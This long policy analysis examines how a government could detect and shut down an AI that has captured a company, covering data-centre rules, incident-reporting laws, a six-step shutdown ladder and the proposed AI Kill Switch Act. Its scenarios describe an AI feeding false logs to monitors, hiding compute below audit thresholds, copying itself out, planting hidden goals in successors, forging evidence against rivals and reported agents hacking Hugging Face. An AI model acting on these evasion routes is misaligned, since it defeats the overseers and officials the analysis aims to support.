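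The order left out data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, those that generated their own power, and those in parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). A second order in September stopped environmental permits for data centres, but the state resumed issuing them in mid-November. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December.

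Applications also give many false alarms. In September, ERCOT excluded 373 projects with a combined demand of 302 gigawatts from its first study. The head of the regulator had said in June that much of the load would never come to Texas. An official looking for a captured company would have to pick out one suspicious project from hundreds, many of which nobody will build.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers count a few more. Many of the measures cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 MW. In Ohio, Urbana and Hubbard voted for outright bans, with 76% and 77% in favour (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for an immediate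 moratorium (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

These votes and the Texas order were responses to electricity bills, water, noise and land use, which people notice whether or not they worry about AI. The measures mostly restrict future projects, and state law often protects a project that already has its approvals. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* counts more than 300 local bans, which have delayed only three developments totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. A captured company that already owned large data centres could benefit, because its competitors would find it harder to build their own.

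Companies can also build smaller data centers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW while their largest ones face delays. The Texas audit starts at 25 MW, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. Forty sites of 24 MW would all fall below that threshold and together provide 960 MW, slightly more than Colossus 2. They would be less convenient than one large site for training a new model, but could run many copies of an existing one.

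### What stays inside the company

A company can gain a large amount of computing power by renting it. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the Colossus 1 data center, which SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns. Anthropic also began using part of Colossus 2 in June 2026. These arrangements became public, but the terms for many sites are secret, and satellite images don't show who is renting the chips.

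The company could also move chips it already has from customers to a hidden project. If it had 1,000 MW of computing and moved 30% of it, the project would have as much power as Colossus 1. The electricity bill might not change. Customers might notice slower service, but the company could blame high demand.

Changes in who makes the decisions are even harder for outsiders to see. A listed company must announce a new chief executive within four business days, but it doesn't have to disclose that its current one has started approving whatever the AI recommends. Outsiders also wouldn't see an AI alter the software that checks invoices or train a hidden goal into its successor. Staff might see some of this, so their accounts would be more useful than satellite images.

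Some laws now require AI developers to report some of what happens inside their companies. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows the California law. The EU's AI Act has rules for providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for the companies that sign it.

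| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| SB 53 | Summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
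| EU AI Act | Model trained with enough computing to count as a systemic risk | 2 weeks |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 15 days for the rest |

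Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI that quietly broke into another company's systems might meet neither condition. The quarterly summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than the public, and cover only risks the developer has assessed.

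The EU AI Act's rules apply to models that a company places on the European market. Its recitals exclude a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An AI that only does research for its developer might fit that description, at least until the research leads to a product.

The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident, which is too late to reveal a well-hidden AI. OpenAI took 55 days from first observing forbidden behaviour to recognise its part in the Hugging Face attack. If the AI needed only 14 days to entrench itself, a report on California's 15th day would be too late even if the company discovered the problem immediately. A report at New York's 72-hour deadline would leave 11 days. At a captured company, the AI might also be writing the report. SB 53 partly guards against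 this by protecting certain safety staff who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger without going through management.

### Routes that need new construction

Takeover routes that rely on physical growth would give the most warning. Outsiders could see the factories and power plants that a company needed to outproduce the rest of the world, or to build an army of drones, well before it dominated. To keep its data centres running after a government cut the power, the company would need turbines like those at Southaven, which neighbours can hear.

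Managers might finish a data centre for ordinary commercial reasons before a misaligned AI ran on it. Satellite images would then show the construction accurately without showing any sign of a takeover plan.

An AI could use what a large AI developer already has to hack other organisations, advise officials, copy itself to other companies' servers, or threaten to withdraw a service that hospitals or ministries depend on. Developing a better successor model might require new chips, or just better algorithms on the existing ones. In these cases, outsiders would probably get their first sign from an employee, a hacked organisation or an incident report.

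A captured bank or shipping line would be in a weaker position, since it probably owns few AI chips. It would have to build a data centre or rent computing power from a cloud provider. Renting might take only days, but the provider would know how much the company was using and could cut it off.

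## Whether a shutdown order could be carried out in time

A cloud provider can cut off a suspicious customer within minutes. If it refused, officials would have to make somebody switch the computers off, and American law gives them few quick ways to do that. The most obvious method is to cut the electricity, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

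The paper is about moderately dangerous AIs running on computers that somebody can identify. It acknowledges that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. It also excludes any AI that could re-establish itself elsewhere before officials detected it and issued an order, because cutting the power would probably not stop it.

Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. It describes a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They distinguish this from misuse and from ordinary breakdowns, which have an owner whom the government can order to act. A captured company doesn't fit neatly into either category, because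 its owners and managers can receive an order but may ask the AI how to respond.

### Six steps, from monitoring to a power cut

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who would act | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
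| 2. Disconnect the AI and cancel its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is itself compromised |
| 5. Force others to disconnect the site from the internet | Network companies, internet exchanges and the data centre's landlord | Officials miss one connection, or their legal powers prove unsuitable |
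| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account and extracts payments labelled as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

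The developer can't shut this agent down, because its licence controls only what the firm may build and sell. Nobody has a complete list of the credentials, so nobody can cancel them all.

The firm is a small example of a captured company, and a large one might be harder to stop. The data centre the firm uses belongs to somebody else, and its operator hasn't been relying on the agent's false logs. Officials could show the operator their evidence and ask it to switch the machines off. The operator might still want a court order before breaking its contract with a customer who insisted that everything was fine.

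Colgan and colleagues give four reasons officials might need the last step. The developer might be unwilling to act, it might be unable to, the AI might have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable AI would try to cause all four problems by deceiving or threatening the same few people, so they are more likely to occur together than if they were independent. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring, all four would occur together in only one in 10,000 cases.

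### When one company fills every role

A large cloud company may develop a model, run it and own the data centre. If an AI captured such a company, the first four steps would all depend on the same management. If four separate firms each had an independent 50% chance of acting in time, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With the same deceived executives making all four decisions, the chance would be only 50%.

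The fifth step might be no more independent, since the biggest cloud companies own much of the fibre that connects their sites. Officials would then have to identify which cables belonged to the company and which to outside carriers, and they might have to rely on records that the AI maintained.

Officials could avoid some of these problems by handing the order to several people in person, including the managers of individual sites, and by bringing their own engineers. They would need more staff to do this as the number of sites grew. Running a model requires far less computing than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the sites that could run a rogue AI to be smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have produced it. If a company had 100 suitable sites and officials had a 95% chance of disconnecting each one at the first attempt, they would have less than a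 1% chance of disconnecting them all.

Automatic shutdown could help because it doesn't have to wait for officials. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, with no single plug to pull. Companies are therefore trying layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and has an AI that monitors other agents' reasoning. Such a system might stop an AI in the hidden phase. But if an AI had already captured the company, it might have helped write the rules for when the system activates.

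If an AI had spread around the world, the government would have much worse options. In a 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer explored three: a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. The first two would also hit hospitals, payment systems and water supplies. If only these options were left, a government would probably regard the AI as entrenched, unless the AI was already causing comparable harm.

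### Why cutting the electricity may not be enough

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty finding the computers, uncertainty about the law and the institutions involved, and backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

In July 2024, many data centres in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of them, left the grid at once after a fault on a transmission line near Fairfax. Reuters (2025) traced the fault to a failed surge protector. Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, puts the sudden drop in demand at about 1.5 gigawatts. The following summer, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days.

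Data-centre owners buy generators and batteries so that a power cut doesn't interrupt their customers. If a utility cut the power to stop an AI, the same equipment would keep it running. If the site had two days of diesel and the AI could still send out a copy of itself about every 13 minutes, it could make more than 200 copies before the fuel ran out.

Officials would do better to disconnect the network before cutting the electricity, or to do both from inside the building. Many computer rooms have an emergency switch that cuts both grid and backup power to the equipment. If the AI were running in only one building, an officer at that switch could do more to stop it than the utility could by cutting grid power.

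Some sites may not depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 59 data centres that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Local opposition and doubts about reliability may keep some from opening. AI developers are already paying for such equipment, and TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* puts Anthropic's investment in on-site gas turbines at $3.4 billion. To cut power to a gas-powered site, officials would have to close a gas pipeline or get somebody to turn off the turbines.

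A sudden shutdown could also hurt people who have nothing to do with the AI. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago when a data centre disconnected from PJM, the grid that serves 13 states. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued a serious warning about data centres. *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) explains that they can drop hundreds of megawatts of demand almost instantly, which can start a chain of failures and cause a widespread blackout. Engineers might therefore want to reduce the load in stages, which could give the AI more time to act.

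Grid operators are gaining control over large customers' power supply, but they want it for managing electricity shortages. Georgia Power will be able to cut supply to a planned OpenAI campus by up to 1,000 of its roughly 3,200 megawatts, according to NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026). The full cut would leave the campus with about 69% of its power. The Spokesman-Review reports that a Texas law of June 2025 also lets the state decide when and how power companies can cut off data centres.

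Schemes to cut data centres' grid power in an emergency usually try to keep the computers running. Spotlight PA (2026) describes a proposal under which PJM, the grid operator, could push large users onto their backup generators. According to ZURB, PJM has said that cuts would start in June 2027 and come with between 30 minutes and a few days of warning. That warning would help a bank keep its website online, but it would also give an AI time to prepare. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that in October federal regulators rejected a scheme to make data centres bear more of the burden in shortages.

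### The federal power over electricity

In an emergency, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order companies to generate electricity or connect to the grid. During a winter storm in early 2026, Secretary Chris Wright let grid operators tell data centres to switch on their backup generators, according to Fortune (2026). This left more grid electricity for other customers.

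The Energy Department would struggle to justify using its emergency power to stop an AI. Its rules define an emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity, and a data centre doesn't cause one just by running a misaligned AI. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit interpreted the power narrowly in a case about a Michigan coal plant. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) explains that the judges limited the power to immediate risks to the grid that require the department in particular to respond.

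But the same case shows that a doubtful order can work for a long time. In May 2025, days before the plant's owner planned to close it, the department ordered it to stay open. The department renewed the order four times, so the plant had to keep operating for 450 days in total. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes the administration's use of wartime and emergency powers to keep coal plants open as a sharp break from earlier presidents' policies.

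Colgan and colleagues' conclusion is therefore about what officials could do lawfully. A president willing to act first and defend the decision later, as Truman was when he seized the steel mills, might get the power cut sooner. The utility would still have to cooperate, and its managers might fear a lawsuit from the data centre more than a warning from the federal government.

A different section, 215A, would help if the AI attacked the grid. The president can declare a grid security emergency in response to a cyberattack or an imminent danger of one, and the energy secretary can then issue orders without a hearing. An AI that had captured a company could avoid triggering this power by not attacking the grid.

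### What presidents, police and soldiers can do

Colgan and colleagues think that if private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) adds that getting a court order to disconnect the AI could take long enough for it to copy itself elsewhere. How long a court needs depends on what officials ask for. The table gives rough times for a prepared government with convincing evidence.

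| Power | What it allows | Possible speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry without a warrant | Police enter at once to prevent death, serious injury or the destruction of evidence | Minutes | Officers need an urgent reason, and their authority ends with the emergency |
| Search warrant | Police search a building and seize computers | Hours | Officers must show probable cause and describe what they want to search and seize |
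| Temporary restraining order | A judge orders a company to stop before hearing its side | Hours to days | It normally lasts at most 14 days, and somebody has to obey or enforce it |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The president closes facilities for wire communication | Hours | The president must proclaim a war or a threat of war |
| Insurrection Act | The president uses the armed forces inside the country | Hours to days | There must be a rebellion or serious obstruction of the law |

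Police powers look the most useful against a single data centre. A federal judge can approve a warrant by telephone, and officers can seize computers used to commit a crime. If an AI had hacked hospitals, investigators could probably show that the computers running it contained evidence of a crime, even if nobody knew whether the law could treat the AI as a criminal.

Police can also act in many places at once if they have time to prepare. A grand jury indicted the people behind Megaupload, a file-sharing company, on 5 January 2012. Two weeks later, officers took control of the company's web addresses and carried out more than 20 search warrants in the United States and eight other countries, some at data centres that hosted its servers. The site went offline the same day, but investigators had spent much longer than two weeks building the case. A government facing an AI might have to find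 the servers, persuade judges in several countries and arrange the raids within days.

Courts have also allowed the government to delete malicious software from other people's computers. In April 2021, the FBI used a warrant to remove hackers' backdoors from hundreds of machines that ran Microsoft's email software, without first asking the owners. Officials could try to delete copies of an AI the same way. But they would need to know which machines had copies, and an AI, unlike the backdoors, might hide its copies or move them to other machines.

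Other emergency laws were not written for shutting down an AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president freeze property, but only if the threat comes substantially from abroad and the property involves a foreign interest. The Defense Production Act can make a company fill the government's orders first, which helps the government obtain more computing power but not turn it off. Export controls can take effect within hours, as they did for Fable 5, but they restrict who may use a model and do not stop it from running.

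Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closer to giving officials the authority they would need for the fifth step on Colgan and colleagues' ladder. But Congress wrote it for telephones and telegraphs, and courts have never decided whether it covers data centres. Its powers over wire communications also require a war or threat of war, and a misaligned AI in an American company might not look like either.

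The armed forces could supply helicopters, engineers and enough soldiers to occupy many sites at once. Federal law generally bars them from domestic law enforcement unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which President George H. W. Bush used on 1 May 1992, two days after riots began in Los Angeles. State governors can also send their National Guard, which is exempt from this restriction while under state command.

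Soldiers would be most useful if people resisted the police or there were too many sites for the police to cover. At a captured company whose managers believed the AI's account, resistance might come mainly from lawyers. The officers might get into the building quickly and then spend hours finding out which machines to shut down. If the armed forces relied on the company's AI for planning, the president would also have to decide whether to give that up at the same time. The Pentagon might then side with the company, as it did with xAI at Southaven.

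### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed a more direct power. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary order an AI company to restrict or shut down its system without going to a judge first. The secretary would act through the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

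The bill applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at current cloud prices. It covers only companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and received at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous year. The cybersecurity agency would have to update these definitions every year.

Companies covered by the bill would have to keep the technical ability to stop their models, block users and suspend suspicious accounts. The secretary could issue an emergency order after any of the following happened outside structured testing:

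- the AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it did something its developer or operator hadn't intended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator hadn't intended

The last two triggers matter most for a takeover because officials wouldn't have to wait for deaths or damage. An AI that gave its company false logs would qualify. The bill requires the response to be proportionate but sets no standard of proof, so a secretary could act on an incident that investigators only partly understood.

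A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill doesn't specify whether that court could suspend an order while it considered the case, so a company's lawyers would probably ask it to.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's files and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The agency would then check compliance by remote monitoring, inspection or other means, which is sensible because an AI could fake the company's confirmation. But the bill doesn't set a deadline in hours for the shutdown itself.

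Disobeying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in 2026, or about $129 million a day, so the larger fine would equal about 16% of its daily revenue. The secretary couldn't impose either fine until the company had received notice and a chance for a hearing. The threat of fines might persuade human executives to comply, but it wouldn't stop an AI that needed only another week.

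Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. California's SB 53 has the same normal deadline, but it also sets a shorter one for imminent danger, which this proposal does not. A commentary on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes another proposal in Congress that would set a seven-day deadline and give the responsible department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents.

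### Who the bill leaves out

The bill's exception for tests could have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke in. The bill requires adversarial testing to take place in a "controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exception ended when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could respond that the wider exception for "structured testing" has no such condition. Lawyers could argue about this for weeks, but a shutdown order would stay in force unless a court suspended it.

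A bigger gap is that the bill may not cover models a company uses only internally. To fall under the bill, a company must make "such technology" available to a third party. If "such technology" means the particular model at issue, a developer could sell an old model to millions of people and run a much more powerful one internally, and the secretary would have no power over the second. In several of the takeover arguments, the trouble starts with internal deployment. The cybersecurity agency might be able to close the gap when it updates the definitions, but it would first have to finish a rule, which a company could challenge.

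The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would probably fall outside the bill too, because it wouldn't earn $500 million from the agent. The developer of the original model might be large enough to be covered, but it couldn't switch the agent off. A captured bank or shipping line could also fall outside the bill if it used AI without selling it.

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to do it. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring companies to have a working shutdown mechanism, which covers the third step on the ladder. But if a company can't or won't use the mechanism, the Act doesn't address the data centre's backup power or internet connections.

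The sponsors introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress record. That was two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the draft on Rep. Ted Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the attack can't have prompted the original text. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, Lieu cited the continuing hacks as a reason to pass the bill before the end of the year.

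The proposal was still a bill in December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members would then have to introduce it again. Democrats won both chambers in November, which may help Lieu, but a president who opposed the new version could veto it. If it became law, the agency would then have 90 days to write the first rules.

### California and Europe

California came close to requiring a shutdown mechanism in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The bill used a threshold of $100 million in training costs and would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down fully. It would therefore have covered models that no customer ever used. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, gives the state no power to switch off an AI.

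The European Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, require its provider to reduce a serious risk, and order the provider to restrict the model's availability in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $47 billion in revenue, that is about $1.4 billion. The largest daily fine under the AI Kill Switch Act would take 70 days to add up to that much.

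The Commission normally has to give a company at least ten working days to respond before it restricts a product, which might already be too long to stop a takeover. It can skip this step in urgent cases.

Geography limits these powers more than procedure does. A company could obey the order completely by withdrawing its model from Europe, and continue to use the model in Texas. The Commission can't send officers to an American data centre. It could still help by giving the US government any evidence it found, particularly if American officials were reluctant to investigate a company they depended on. If the data centre were in Europe, national police and courts would have to enforce the shutdown.

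### The dangers of a fast shutdown power

A government that can close an AI company within hours can also do so for bad reasons. The courts' disagreement over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives companies reason to worry. An administration could use this power to threaten a company that criticised it, favour a competitor, or demand control of a model in exchange for leaving it running.

Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, has warned about misuse and false assurance. Officials might think a legally required switch had solved the problem, even if an AI had already copied itself to computers that the switch didn't control. They might then spend less on detection or allow riskier uses. Companies might similarly treat passing an annual shutdown test as a reason to give the AI more access.

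The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandated switch would itself be dangerous. One reason to take this seriously is that attackers could target the switch. If hospitals and power companies relied on AI to defend their networks, a hacker might trigger the switch to disable those defences during an attack. A misaligned AI could also use the switch to disable a competing AI that was helping the government.

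The AI could get the switch used against a competitor by deceiving the person in charge of it, without hacking the switch itself. It could forge logs showing that the competitor's model had tried to escape, and send them to officials through an employee who believed they were real. An order that stopped the competitor for three months would double the lead of a company already three months ahead. The Fable 5 case shows how quickly a warning from another company can lead to an order, though nobody has suggested that Amazon invented its findings about that model.

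Honest officials would also make mistakes. Suppose they received 1,000 alarms and ten were real. If they acted on 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, they would shut down nine dangerous systems and about 50 harmless ones. About 85% of the shutdowns would be errors. After the first few mistaken shutdowns, companies and courts would probably become less willing to cooperate, and officials might hesitate to act on a real alarm.

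Requiring more people to agree would prevent some of these errors but take longer. A commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes the problem as a choice between a concentrated authority that people can abuse and a diffuse one that is useless when it matters.

A government could reduce the conflict by setting different rules for short pauses and longer shutdowns. It might let one official disconnect a model for 48 hours but require a judge to approve anything longer. The company would be compensated automatically if the alarm proved false. During the pause, independent engineers could examine the original records rather than a summary from the company or its accuser. This would limit the harm from a bad order, but a hospital might not be able to do without its AI even for 48 hours. The government would need to arrange and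 test a replacement before it had any reason to suspect the company.
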